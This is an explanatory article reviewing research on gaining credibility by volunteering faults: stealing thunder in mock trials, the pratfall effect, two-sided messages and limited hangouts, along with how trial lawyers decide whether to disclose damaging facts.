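# Admitting Minor Faults to Win Credibility: Stealing Thunder, the Pratfall Effect and Limited Hangouts

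## What does it mean to gain credibility by admitting a fault?

People who want others to believe them sometimes volunteer a weakness. For example, a defence lawyer tells the jury about the client's earlier conviction before the prosecutor can, or a company announces a defect in its product before a newspaper finds it. Researchers in psychology, law and marketing have studied the practice under several names, mostly by experiment. Audiences often think better of a speaker who reveals a weakness than of one whose opponent reveals it.

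A man selling a used car might point out a scratch on the door and say nothing about a gearbox he knows is failing. Mentioning the scratch may well make the buyer trust him more, and an experimenter can measure this effect by letting only some buyers hear the remark. Whether the seller deserves the extra trust is a separate question, which depends on what he is hiding about the gearbox. The experiments on confession mostly measure how the audience reacts. Their speakers are usually invented characters in a short text, so the experiments can't check whether the speaker is actually honest.

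### Four related ideas

Stealing thunder means revealing damaging information about oneself or one's client before someone else does. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, distinguish it from an apology, since a politician can announce that his campaign took forbidden money without explaining it or expressing regret.

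The pratfall effect is the finding that a small blunder can make a highly able person more liked and an average person less liked. A two-sided message is a persuasive message that includes points against its own position. It is refutational if it also rebuts those points and non-refutational if it does not. "Limited hangout" is an intelligence term for admitting part of a damaging truth to keep the more damaging part hidden.

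| | Who reveals the fault | Deliberate? | What the audience rates | Is something worse withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing thunder | The person at fault, or a representative | Yes | Honesty, credibility, guilt, willingness to vote | Possibly, but experiments normally supply only one fault |
| Pratfall effect | Nobody announces it; the audience witnesses it | No, or it appears not to be | Liking | No |
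| Two-sided message | The persuader | Yes | Agreement, credibility, intention to buy | Not as part of the definition |
| Limited hangout | The person or organisation with the secret | Yes | Honesty, and whether the account seems complete | Yes, by definition |

The car seller's remark is a partial admission, which is any admission that leaves out a more serious fault the speaker knows about, whatever the motive. It is a limited hangout only if he mentioned the scratch to distract the buyer from the gearbox. He might instead have mentioned the scratch out of habit and kept quiet about the gearbox out of embarrassment, but the buyer would still end up with the faulty gearbox.

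A result from one row of the table doesn't necessarily apply to another. Spilling a drink doesn't show whether someone is willing to tell the truth, and an audience can like a person it wouldn't believe.

### What credibility consists of

Perceived credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker. *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (Kotowski, 2004) uses the standard division into expertise, which is being in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is being inclined to tell it. This division goes back to Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley in 1953. A mechanic selling his own car has plenty of expertise, but the buyer may doubt his trustworthiness. Pointing out a scratch should mainly affect how trustworthy he seems, since noticing a scratch takes no expertise.

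Audiences do not always judge expertise and trustworthiness separately. Kotowski had 180 American students rate characters in three short scenarios on both. The correlations between the two ratings ranged from .88 to .99, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Kotowski merged them into a single score.

More recently, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues have counted being unbiased as part of credibility, alongside honesty and knowledge, because an honest and well-informed person can still have a slanted view. This distinction matters for the best-known experiment on why people believe a speaker who takes a position they didn't expect.

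### Why people believe a statement against interest

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published that experiment in 1978. Wood (1978) also describes it in a master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting the local river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers worded the description so that participants began with no strong view either way.

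The participants then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor. Every version of the speech argued for protecting the river, but the lawyer had past ties either to industry or to environmental groups, and the audience was either company workers or environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

These details gave readers two possible reasons to distrust the speaker. Readers who learned that the lawyer had worked with environmentalists could expect a knowledge bias, a lopsided picture of the facts that the speaker sincerely holds. Those who learned that the listeners were environmentalists could expect a reporting bias, a willingness to distort the truth to please the audience. A pro-river speech defied the first expectation when the lawyer was a former ally of industry, and the second when the listeners were company workers.

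In both cases the speaker who defied the expectation persuaded more, but the ratings of sincerity differed. Readers judged the candidate insincere when he told a crowd what it wanted to hear, so defying a reporting bias made him look more sincere. When his speech merely matched his background, readers thought he meant what he said but had a skewed view of the facts. Kotowski's later summary omits this difference and says that speakers who defied an expected bias seemed more honest and sincere.

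Wood explains the result with two principles from the social psychologist Harold Kelley. A listener can attribute a speaker's position to pressure from the situation, to the speaker's own leanings, or to the facts. If pressure or leanings would have produced the statement anyway, the listener gives less weight to the facts as its cause, which Kelley called discounting. If the speaker had reason to say the opposite, the listener infers that the facts were strong enough to overcome that reason, which Kelley called augmentation. The buyer of the car reasons the same way and concludes that the seller must be telling the truth, because sellers do not normally talk down their own goods.

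That inference is sound about the scratch but doubtful when the buyer extends it to the rest of the car. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's candidate risked losing votes over the river, and readers then believed him on that same subject. The car seller, by contrast, gives up very little by admitting a scratch the buyer could have found by walking round the car, and is then believed about things the buyer cannot check.

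Kotowski retells a similar observation by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. A waiter would warn customers that the dish they had ordered was not good that evening and suggest a slightly cheaper one. Since tips are a percentage of the bill, he seemed to be acting against his own financial interest. Customers concluded that he knew the kitchen and was on their side, so they ordered and tipped more. This is an observation of one waiter, not an experiment, but it shows how someone can recover a small, visible sacrifice through the trust it creates.

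Discounting also implies that a confession should add less credibility when the audience thinks the truth was coming out anyway. The evidence on this is mixed. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite 2018 work by Krylova, Longacre and Phillips, in which people who confessed seemed more credible when discovery had been unlikely. Kotowski varied whether readers knew that somebody else could reveal the information, and found no reliable difference in credibility in any of the three scenarios. This null result is weak evidence, because the students had to read a 25-page booklet and some complained about its length. Kotowski suspected that they had not been motivated to think about what they read.

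### Three comparison conditions

Whether an admission helps depends on the alternative, so a full experiment on stealing thunder has three groups. In the self-disclosure group, the audience hears the bad news from the person concerned. In the third-party disclosure group, which mock-trial studies call "thunder", it hears the same news from an opponent, a journalist or an official. In the no-disclosure control group, it never hears the news.

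In the earlier studies Kotowski reviewed, speakers commonly did best when the audience never learned of the fault, worse when they confessed it, and worst when somebody else exposed it. Confessing therefore helps only if somebody else would otherwise expose the fault.

One of Kotowski's own scenarios shows the pattern in numbers. The character was applying for a job as a bank teller, and an earlier employer had fired the applicant for stealing money. On a seven-point scale of credibility, the applicant scored:

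- 4.66 when readers never learned of the theft;
- between 3.78 and 4.06 when the applicant revealed it, depending on the version;
- 3.44 when someone else revealed it.

All four versions of the confession scored reliably lower than silence, and only the one that scored 4.06 was reliably higher than exposure by someone else. On a scale from 1 to 100, the applicant's persuasiveness rating was 67 for silence, 53 for exposure and 42 to 48 for confession. This departs from the usual order, but the difference between exposure and confession could be due to chance. In the other two scenarios, one legal and one about dating, confession did not differ reliably from silence or exposure on any measure.

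A speaker deciding whether to confess a fault does not know whether it will come out anyway. Write N for the speaker's standing if nobody finds out, S for standing after a confession, T for standing after exposure, and p for the chance of exposure if the speaker stays silent. Confessing gives the better expected result when p is greater than (N − S) / (N − T). With the credibility scores from the bank-teller scenario, the threshold falls between 49 and 72 per cent, depending on which confession is used. These figures come from a single invented applicant and should not guide anyone's decision, but the formula shows why the same confession can be wise for one speaker and harmful to another. The formula leaves out conscience and any duty to disclose.

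Admitting a fault usually works less well than having it never come up, but there is at least one exception. In an unpublished 1996 experiment by Zablocki, which Kotowski describes, a person asked participants face to face for a date, and some participants were told that the person had recently been diagnosed with a curable sexually transmitted disease. Of those who heard this from the person, 70 per cent agreed to the date, compared with 60 per cent of those who heard nothing about it and 50 per cent of those who heard it from someone else. The admission itself may have given participants a reason to want to meet the person.

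Many studies have no control group in which the fault goes undisclosed. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues left it out deliberately because they define stealing thunder as a comparison with third-party disclosure. They pooled six experiments with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students, who read about a politician who had taken money from a prohibited donor or a doctor who had failed a patient after surgery. Compared with third-party disclosure, confession made the person seem more trustworthy (r = .13), credible (r = .09) and expert (r = .08).

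The effect size r runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that two versions of a message did equally well, and otherwise the sign shows which did better. As a rule of thumb, an r of .10 means that about 55% of people who received the better version give a rating above the overall midpoint, compared with 45% of those who received the other.

In the main experiment of the six, 201 students rated the politician's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when he was exposed and 4.75 when he confessed. Confessing raised his rating by about one point but left it below the middle of the scale.

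Trust rose further when the politician or doctor also explained why he was confessing, for instance by saying that he did not want to break the public's trust. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report the same r of .13 for this extra gain as for confessing alone, and conclude that the explanation roughly doubled the benefit. But the test statistic for the extra gain is only about half as large as the one for confessing (3.61 against 6.97), so the true gain was probably smaller. Still, the explanation added no new fact about the offence, and a dishonest politician could have given it just as easily.

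An r near .10 is ordinary for persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, collected 30 meta-analyses, each pooling studies of one choice a persuader can make, such as using humour or stating a conclusion outright. The average effect in a typical meta-analysis was about .10. These figures compare two versions of a message, so both versions may work well even when r is small.

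Across 107 studies with 20,111 people, two-sided messages were on average no more or less persuasive than one-sided ones (r = −.002). Results vary widely, though, and O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −.28 to .27. Part of this variation depends on whether the speaker answers the awkward point after raising it. Messages that answer it tend to persuade better than one-sided messages on topics other than advertising, while messages that leave it unanswered tend to persuade worse.

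## Does revealing damaging evidence first help a side in a mock trial?

Trials suit research on stealing thunder because lawyers often know that the other side has found a damaging fact and will use it. But real juries are hard to study. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of research on juries, recounts how researchers recorded several deliberations in an American federal court in 1955. After strong protest, the federal government and most states banned access to the jury room. Psychologists therefore rely heavily on mock trials, in which volunteers read or hear an invented case and give a verdict. Experimenters can run the same trial several times and change only who mentions the damaging fact.

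### The first experiments

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the tactic on two cases, one of which was a criminal trial for assault that 257 students read or heard. The damaging evidence was the defendant's previous convictions for the same crime. In the control group, nobody mentioned the convictions. In the third-party disclosure group, the prosecutor brought them up at the end of the defendant's testimony. In the self-disclosure group, the defence lawyer brought them up and the prosecutor then repeated them.

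Jurors were most likely to believe in the defendant's guilt when the prosecutor revealed the convictions, less likely when the defence did, and least likely when they never heard of them. Kotowski found that this ranking was usual in the earlier work. But in *Playing with Fire*, a review of this research for lawyers, Stanchi (2008) points out another difference between the versions. When the defence revealed the convictions, its lawyer also argued that they had no bearing on guilt, and the judge repeated this in the jury instructions. Some of the benefit may have come from the judge.

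The civil case, which 148 students heard, concerned a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. The plaintiff's expert relied on medical records to testify that asbestos had caused the cancer. In an earlier trial, however, he had testified that medical records were not a scientifically valid way to establish the cause. In one version the defence lawyer brought this up, and the expert replied that on such a controversial issue an expert could testify for either side. In another version the expert brought it up himself and gave the same explanation. The share of jurors who found for the plaintiff was:

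- 58 per cent when they never heard about the earlier testimony;
- 65 per cent when the expert revealed it;
- 43 per cent when the defence lawyer revealed it.

The asbestos case is a better test than the assault case because jurors heard the same rather weak explanation whoever raised the matter. The difference between 65 and 43 per cent was statistically reliable. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about 3 to 41 points. The expert's 7-point lead over silence could easily be due to chance.

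Jurors found the expert more credible when he raised the earlier testimony himself than when the defence lawyer did, and about as credible as when they never heard of it. But this made no reliable difference to whether they thought asbestos had caused the cancer, which he had come to prove.

Williams and colleagues then used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how far one measured quantity could account for the link between two others. The results suggested that self-disclosure changed verdicts by making the speaker more credible. But Stanchi notes that in the assault trial, the defendant's credibility rose only marginally when his own side revealed the convictions. Path analysis also can't establish which judgement came first. A juror who has already decided to acquit may then rate the defendant as believable.

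The timing of the admission seems to matter only in that it must come before the prosecution reveals the fact. The Hebrew-language *Immunity to the "Stealing Thunder" Persuasion Tactic* (Weimann-Saks, 2013) reports that the 1993 team tried both early and fairly late admissions and found that both worked, as long as they came before the prosecutor's disclosure. In later work reviewed in *Revealing the Worst First* (Williams and Dolnik, 2001), defendants who admitted the fact after the prosecution had revealed it gained nothing.

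### Rival explanations

There are several accounts of why jurors might go easier on a side that volunteers a damaging fact, and they make different predictions.

According to the credibility explanation, a defendant who speaks against his own interest seems honest, as the car seller did, so jurors give more weight to the rest of his testimony.

In the change-of-meaning explanation, the juror again notices that the defendant has said something against his own interest, but explains this by deciding that the fact can't be as bad as it sounds. The juror doesn't have to think any better of the defendant. The psychologist Solomon Asch had argued in the 1940s that people interpret the same statement differently depending on who they believe made it. Sponsorship theory, which some trial lawyers follow, starts from the same observation but predicts that jurors will treat the fact as more important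 because the side it hurts chose to present it.

The scarcity explanation is that people tend to value information more when it seems rare or secret. If only the prosecutor mentions the drinking or the convictions, jurors may suspect that the defence was hiding them and pay extra attention. If the defence mentions them first, the prosecutor is repeating what jurors already know.

Trial lawyers often describe the tactic as inoculation. In the early inoculation experiments, which Stanchi describes, people read about beliefs that nobody around them disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Those who first read an attack on the belief together with a rebuttal were better at resisting a later attack. Those who read only supporting arguments did about as well as people who had read nothing. Jurors, however, have no settled belief in the defendant's innocence to protect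 and may not care enough to argue mentally with the prosecutor, so researchers looked for another explanation for the courtroom results.

Weimann-Saks also lists several good reasons to expect the tactic to backfire. First impressions tend to affect how people judge what comes later, so an early confession could spoil the rest of the defendant's case. Hearing a fact from both sides makes it easier to remember. An admission also removes any doubt that the damaging fact is true, because people are more likely to believe a statement that goes against the speaker's own interest.

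### Testing the explanations

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, set out to separate these accounts. Their mock jurors read a transcript from the trial of a driver accused of causing another driver's death in a head-on collision. The prosecution said he had been speeding and had veered into the wrong lane, while the defence blamed the slow arrival of the emergency services. The damaging fact was that he had been drinking beforehand. The machine for testing his blood alcohol had broken, so jurors could learn of the drinking only from his testimony. In one version he volunteered it to his own lawyer, and in another the prosecutor drew it out of him.

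One experiment examined framing, which here means playing down the damaging fact. Lawyers usually assume that framing is the only reason to reveal damaging evidence first. In one self-disclosure version, the driver said he had drunk a little but felt safe to drive, and in another he admitted the drinking without explaining it.

The bare admission led to reliably fewer guilty verdicts than third-party disclosure, while the drop from the framed admission could have been due to chance. Yet only the framed admission made the driver more credible, so credibility doesn't seem to explain the reduction in guilty verdicts.

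Dolnik and colleagues thought that jurors might have found this driver's excuse self-serving, and that a better framing could have helped. O'Keefe and Hoeken report that persuaders outside advertising do worse when they leave an awkward point unanswered, which also gives a lawyer some reason to prepare an answer. But the studies of two-sided messages compare raising a weakness with never mentioning it, while the mock-trial research compares raising it first with letting the opponent raise it.

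The other experiment used the bare admission and varied whether the prosecutor then repeated the fact or never used it. The two versions led to similar verdicts, and both led to fewer guilty verdicts than third-party disclosure did. This does not fit the "old news" form of the scarcity explanation, which implies that the tactic works by making the prosecutor's repetition seem stale and so should help less when there is no repetition.

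This result counts against the "old news" idea but does not rule out part of the scarcity explanation. Jurors might react badly to a fact that the prosecutor seems to have forced a reluctant defendant to reveal, and no version of the trial tested this possibility separately. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues still cite scarcity to explain why a more detailed confession can do more good than a vague one.

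To test the change-of-meaning explanation, Dolnik and colleagues asked jurors how strong the evidence against the driver was and how much it damaged his case. The questions covered the speeding and the forensic evidence of veering as well as the drinking. Jurors who had heard the driver volunteer the drinking rated the evidence as weaker and less damaging than those who had heard the prosecutor extract it. This result supports the explanation but has the same weakness as the 1993 path analysis. The researchers acknowledged that the ratings don't show whether jurors played down the evidence and then acquitted, or acquitted and then played down the evidence to justify themselves.

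In another version of the trial, the prosecutor accused the driver of trying to manipulate the jury by being the first to reveal the drinking. The benefit disappeared, and verdicts did not differ reliably from those after third-party disclosure. Any opponent who recognises the tactic can easily make the same accusation. The result also suggests that the effect depends on jurors believing the admission is spontaneous. A juror who sees that the admission serves the defendant's interest no longer has to work out why the defendant would reveal something damaging.

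### The dispute over credibility

Dolnik and colleagues also tested credibility with a mediation analysis, which asks whether one variable affects another by way of a third. They used a procedure that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. As Kotowski sets it out, three things must hold:

1. Self-disclosure changes the verdict, compared with third-party disclosure.
2. Self-disclosure changes credibility.
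3. The effect of self-disclosure on the verdict shrinks reliably when the analysis holds credibility constant.

To see why the last condition matters, suppose two jurors find the driver equally credible, but one heard him volunteer that he had been drinking and the other heard the prosecutor draw it out of him. If the tactic works only through credibility, both jurors should be equally likely to convict. If the juror who heard him volunteer it is still more lenient, credibility does not fully explain the tactic's effect.

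In the simplest linear version of the analysis, the total effect c splits into two parts:

c = c′ + a × b

The effect of confessing on credibility is a, the effect of credibility on the verdict is b, and the effect of confessing on the verdict with credibility held constant is c′. If confessing affects the verdict only through credibility, c′ is zero, and if none of the effect goes through credibility, c′ equals the total effect, c. In the 2003 data, c′ was not reliably smaller than c, so credibility did not meet the third condition.

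Kotowski thought this test inadequate for two reasons. The first was how credibility was measured. Two jurors can give the driver the same credibility score even if one thinks he is honest but foolish and the other thinks he is shrewd but dishonest. If trustworthiness and expertise affect verdicts differently, a single score will hide that. The 1993 team combined answers to three questions, one each about being trustworthy, prepared and convincing, while the 2003 team was vague about what it had combined. Neither team reported how reliable its measure was, and the two may not have measured the same thing.

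The other reason is that a tactic can work in several ways at once. If revealing the evidence first also changes what the evidence means to jurors, it will still affect verdicts after the analysis controls for credibility.

The complaint about reliability is the stronger one. A noisy measure of credibility makes b look smaller than it is, so the analysis can miss a real route. Kotowski's own data don't support the need to separate expertise from trustworthiness, because students barely distinguished between them. The argument about several routes only partly explains the 2003 result. A second route would explain why some of the effect remained, but removing credibility's share should still have made the effect smaller. That reduction would go unnoticed only if the share or the sample was small. The framing experiment also supports the 2003 result, without any mediation analysis, since the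 driver's credibility and his chances of acquittal did not rise together.

### Kotowski's own experiment

Kotowski proposed a model that combines the two main explanations. In this model, confessing makes the speaker more credible, which makes the confessed fact seem less bad, which in turn makes the speaker more persuasive. Kotowski tested the model with different versions of three scenarios. In some, the speaker also responded to the damaging fact, which should have made the speaker seem more expert. Others told readers that somebody else could reveal the fact, which should have made the speaker seem less trustworthy.

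Neither change had the predicted effect. Kotowski tested the two changes and their combination in each of the three scenarios, on three outcomes (credibility, how bad the fact seemed, and persuasiveness), making 27 statistical tests in all. Only one gave a reliable result, about as many as chance alone would produce, and it was the opposite of what was predicted. In the dating scenario, a character called Kelly admits having a sexually transmitted infection. Readers rated Kelly's persuasiveness at about 62 out of 100 after a plain admission, but between 51 and 56 when Kelly added that the diagnosis made no sense and that a second opinion was on the way. Kotowski thought this reply sounded more like an excuse than an answer.

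The legal scenario, which is closest to a mock trial, was a weak test of confessing first because the damaging fact did almost no harm when someone else revealed it, which left almost nothing for a confession to repair. Readers acted as arbitrators in a case against a bicycle maker whose pedals had snapped and injured riders. The damaging fact was that the company had recently used weaker pedals than before. Readers rated the company's lawyer 3.71 out of 7 for credibility when an independent investigation revealed this, compared with 3.90 when they never learned of it. The persuasiveness scores were 46 and 48 out of 100.

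Readers' judgments of how bad the fact seemed are harder to reconcile with change of meaning. Each scenario had four versions of the confession, giving twelve comparisons with third-party disclosure. In eleven, readers judged the fact slightly worse when the speaker confessed it than when someone else revealed it. None of these differences was reliable on its own, and the comparisons within a scenario share a control group, so this is only weak evidence, but it is the opposite of what Dolnik and colleagues found.

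Each group had 30 readers. If the true gain in credibility is as small as the pooled r of .09 from Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, a comparison of two groups that size would detect it only about one time in ten. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that stealing thunder doesn't work, though it does count against the idea that the effect is large and universal.

### The dating studies

Zablocki's 1996 dating experiment, set outside the courtroom, is the exception to the usual ranking, because more people said yes after a confession than after silence. *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012) describes the procedure. While men waited for an experiment to begin, a flirtatious woman, secretly the researcher's assistant, asked them out. In the self-disclosure group, she told them that she had herpes. In the third-party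 group, nobody told them, but they saw a bottle of her herpes medicine.

Struthers and McMinn also report that the differences were not statistically significant because the sample was small, so the experiment can't establish that confessing works better than staying silent, even in dating. Its main strength is that the men responded to a request made in person, whereas in most of the other research people rate characters on paper. Kotowski raises a related problem with the claim that the tactic works better in some settings than in others. The dating study counted acceptances, the political studies used ratings and the trials used verdicts, so nobody can tell whether the results differed because of the setting or the measure.

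Two other dating studies found no advantage of self-disclosure over third-party disclosure. El-Hajje (1993) showed people video advertisements in which either the person on screen or a fact sheet revealed a past drinking problem. In Law (2008), participants found a potential partner most desirable when they did not know he had HIV. Among those who did know, who had told them made no reliable difference.

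### Attention and experience

If the tactic fails once a prosecutor points it out, jurors who think hard about the case might see through it on their own. Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006) tested this in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, using a criminal trial in which the damaging fact was again the defendant's record. Some jurors heard a quiet, fast recording full of complicated language. They also had to judge its sound quality as they listened, and the researchers told them they were only helping to calibrate the materials. The other jurors heard a clear recording and were told that their answers mattered.

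Self-disclosure reduced guilty verdicts only among the distracted jurors. Stanchi adds that the attentive jurors were, if anything, more likely to convict after the defence had revealed the record. They may have resented what looked like manipulation, or suspected that the disclosure was biasing them and overcorrected. Credibility did seem to explain the effect among the distracted jurors, who could not follow the arguments closely and apparently used the impression of honesty as a shortcut. Credibility may therefore matter more in some conditions than in others, which could explain part of the disagreement between the 1993 and 2003 results.

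The evidence on attention is mixed, however. Kotowski cites an unpublished 1995 study by Ondrus and Williams that found a larger effect when people were not mentally busy. Kotowski also suspected that bored readers had failed to show the effect, but in the 2006 study the jurors it worked on were the inattentive ones. A reader who has stopped paying attention altogether may differ from a juror who is trying to follow a difficult recording, but no experiment has compared the two.

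Struthers and McMinn asked 120 students to memorise a two-digit or sixteen-digit number before reading about a Black man with a conviction for assault. The man's traits either fitted a racial stereotype or did not. The students' overall impression of him was the same whether he revealed the conviction, the narrator revealed it or nobody did, and the memory task had no clear effect. However, the students were split into twelve groups of about ten, so the study could detect only large differences. The sixteen-digit number may also have been so hard that some students gave up on it.

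Judges often hear lawyers use such tactics. Weimann-Saks gave a version of the drink-driving case to 25 retired Israeli judges, who had served for an average of 20 years, and to 103 other retirees. The judges' responses did not differ reliably depending on who revealed the drinking. The other retirees felt much warmer towards the driver when he revealed it himself, averaging 7.0 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.7, but they were no less likely to find him guilty.

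Weimann-Saks's conclusion that experience makes people immune to the tactic is stronger than the data support. With only 12 or 13 judges in each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and many of the judges approached refused to fill in the questionnaire. Among the other retirees, about 70 read the third-party version and 32 the self-disclosure version, an oddly uneven split for random assignment. The published test statistic for these retirees' warmer feelings also does not match the reported significance level. On the question that matters most to a defendant, the tactic failed with both groups, even though the same case had produced a clear effect in 2003.

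### How far the results carry over to real trials

Most of the jurors in these experiments were students. Williams and colleagues recruited theirs from introductory psychology classes at two large universities in the American Midwest. Diamond, Casper and colleagues criticize the wider research on how jurors react to attorneys for mostly using college students instead of people called for jury service. Students who read a shortened transcript also don't see a defendant, and their verdict doesn't affect anyone's freedom.

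The experiments measured individual verdicts, whereas real jurors deliberate first. How much this matters may depend on the type of case. Most research on criminal juries had found little effect of deliberation, but in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, a study of civil juries, deliberation changed the damages that jurors awarded. Deliberation could matter for stealing thunder in particular, because one sceptical juror could tell the others that the defence had raised the convictions only to reduce their impact. The 2003 experiment suggests that such a remark could cancel the benefit.

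Many of the studies also make the tactic look better than it should, because the side that keeps quiet about a bad fact never answers it. A lawyer would normally do so once the opponent brings it up. The defence in the assault trial didn't, so Stanchi argues that the study mainly shows that admitting and explaining a bad fact is better than leaving an attack unanswered. The asbestos trial is the important exception, because the expert gave his explanation in both versions.

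Direct replications are scarce, and the clearest successes come from one circle of researchers, including Kipling Williams, who co-wrote the 1993, 2003 and 2006 papers. Kotowski compared confession with third-party disclosure 36 times across the three scenarios and found one reliable gain, in the credibility of the bank-teller applicant. Struthers and McMinn found no overall gain, and Weimann-Saks found warmer feelings but no change in verdict. These independent studies were small or changed the set-up considerably, so they do not refute the earlier results. But a defence lawyer who expects the 22-point advantage of the asbestos trial is relying on one experiment with 148 students, and a much smaller benefit would better fit the evidence as a whole.

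## When do trial lawyers disclose weaknesses, and what do courts say?

American law schools and trial manuals taught lawyers to volunteer bad facts long before psychologists first tested the idea in 1993. According to Stanchi, lawyers all told that study's researchers that a side should never withhold a bad fact. A minority of lawyers give the opposite advice, and the United States Supreme Court has put some defendants who follow the majority's advice at a disadvantage.

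### Drawing the sting

Lawyers often call the tactic "drawing the sting" and normally do it during direct examination, when they question their own witness before the opponent does. In the usual sequence, according to *Dealing with Bad Facts* (Brogdon, 2017), the lawyer first asks the judge to keep the damaging fact from the jury. The lawyer raises it with the jury only if the judge refuses or there is no legitimate ground for asking.

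The simplest reason for disclosing a weakness first is to describe it before someone hostile does. Jurors also punish concealment. Brogdon quotes the trial lawyer Gerry Spence, who held that people can forgive a wrong but not one followed by a cover-up, and that they have little patience for explanations that come after exposure. Jurors may also take silence as a sign that the lawyer has no answer. Judges remember who has misled them, so a reputation for hiding things can weaken a lawyer's arguments in later cases.

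The law professor Geoffrey Hazard argued that the strongest position in a close case is to concede as much as possible without giving up the case, because the court then has to reject as little as possible of what the other side says. Stanchi extends this reasoning from legal arguments to facts. A lawyer who admits that a client had been drinking, for example, only has to persuade jurors that the drinking did not cause the crash.

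Lawyers who disclose a weakness disagree about how much to say. Some mention it briefly in the middle of friendly testimony so that it doesn't stand out, while others explain it fully and then answer it. Stanchi recommends placing it among favourable material but confronting it openly.

### Sponsorship theory

Robert Klonoff and Paul Colby, two former federal prosecutors, attacked this advice in their 1990 book *Sponsorship Strategy*. According to Stanchi's account of their theory, jurors regard lawyers as hired guns and assume each one is presenting the best possible case. A juror who hears a lawyer volunteer a bad fact will conclude that even the best version of the case had to include it, so it must matter. The juror will also assume the lawyer has described the fact as favorably as the truth allows, and will dismiss any excuse as self-serving.

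Suppose a woman sues an employer for discrimination, and an earlier employer had fired her. Most trial lawyers would ask her to explain the firing before the defence could bring it up. Klonoff and Colby's sponsorship theory recommends leaving it out, even if her lawyer expects the defence to use it, and answering it late. Her lawyer could tell the jury in the closing speech that an old job has nothing to do with this case. Jurors are more likely to believe that from a lawyer who has never treated the firing as important.

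The evidence does not settle how jurors interpret a volunteered fact. The 2003 drink-driving experiment counts against sponsorship theory, while Kotowski's results weakly support it. Stanchi argues that if jurors see lawyers as hired guns, as the theory assumes, lawyers may have reason to be more candid. People also know that advertisers are trying to sell them something, yet admitting a flaw in an advertisement without rebutting it tends to make the seller more credible.

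### The Rice and Leggett experiment

In 1993 Douglas Rice and Ellen Leggett ran an experiment, described by Stanchi, that compared sponsorship theory with the usual advice. Mock jurors watched videotaped opening statements from a civil trial over the death of a young man whose car had overturned on the way home from a party. His family blamed the manufacturer, saying the car tended to roll over. The weakness in their case was that he had been drinking.

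All the jurors heard the manufacturer's lawyer rely heavily on the young man's drinking. In one version, the family's lawyer, who spoke first, never mentioned it. In the other, the lawyer warned jurors that the defence would blame the drinking, and answered that he was not known as a drinker and that his blood alcohol had been within the legal limit.

Jurors who heard this warning and answer were more likely to discount the manufacturer's argument and found the family's lawyer more honest, persuasive and effective. They rated the manufacturer's lawyer less honest and more nervous than the other jurors did, even though both groups heard the same defence statement. In interviews, jurors from the other group said it would have made a difference if the family's lawyer had confronted the drinking.

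This experiment and the 1993 mock trials don't settle whether disclosure is the better strategy, although Brogdon treats them as definitive proof that it is. Only one of Rice and Leggett's two groups learned that the driver was within the legal limit, which is a good reason to discount the drinking no matter who mentions it. As in the assault trial, the side that kept quiet also never answered the attack, an objection that Klonoff and Colby raised in 2000. The jurors heard only opening statements, so a lawyer following sponsorship theory would not yet have had a chance to reply.

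A fairer test would give both groups the same answer and change only whether it came before or after the attack. The asbestos trial came close to this, and answering first helped. However, the damaging fact concerned the expert's own consistency, and lawyers also have to deal with bad facts about the merits of a case. Stanchi cites research on the 1988 presidential campaign in which answering early worked better against attacks on character. Against attacks on policy, answering afterwards worked better with voters who had weak party loyalties. If jurors are similar, a lawyer facing an undecided jury might do better to wait when the bad fact concerns the merits.

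### When disclosure pays

Stanchi concludes that lawyers should generally disclose a damaging fact, but only when the opponent is certain to raise it and the lawyers have a direct answer to it. A direct answer shows that the fact is untrue or irrelevant. Arguing that other facts outweigh it is riskier, because studies of such replies have had mixed results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these two conditions work together. Suppose a lawyer puts the client's chance of winning at 80 per cent if the fact never emerges (N), 60 per cent if the lawyer reveals it (S) and 40 per cent if the opponent does (T). If p is the chance that the opponent will raise it, staying silent gives an expected chance of winning of:

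(1 − p) × 80 + p × 40 = 80 − 40p

Disclosure gives 60 whatever the opponent does, so it is better than silence when p is greater than one half. The formula from the bank-teller example, (N − S) / (N − T), gives the same threshold. The numerator is the loss from disclosing a fact that would have stayed hidden, and the denominator is the loss if the opponent exposes it.

A strong answer to the weakness makes disclosing it less damaging. If the answer raises S to 70, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, whereas a weak answer that leaves S at 45 raises it to 87.5 per cent. But a lawyer can also use a good answer after the opponent has attacked. If a late reply raises T from 40 to 50 while S stays at 60, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. Klonoff and Colby in effect claim that S is usually lower than T. The threshold would then exceed 100 per cent, so disclosure wouldn't be worthwhile even if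 exposure were certain.

Lawyers can misjudge whether a weakness will come out. Each side can demand a good deal of information from the other before trial, but Stanchi notes that opponents may not take in a damaging item or realise how damaging it is. Most lawyers keep quiet about a bad fact if they have no duty to disclose it and the opponent seems unlikely to raise it. The weaknesses they volunteer are therefore mostly ones the jury would have heard anyway, so jurors can learn little from them about what else a lawyer knows.

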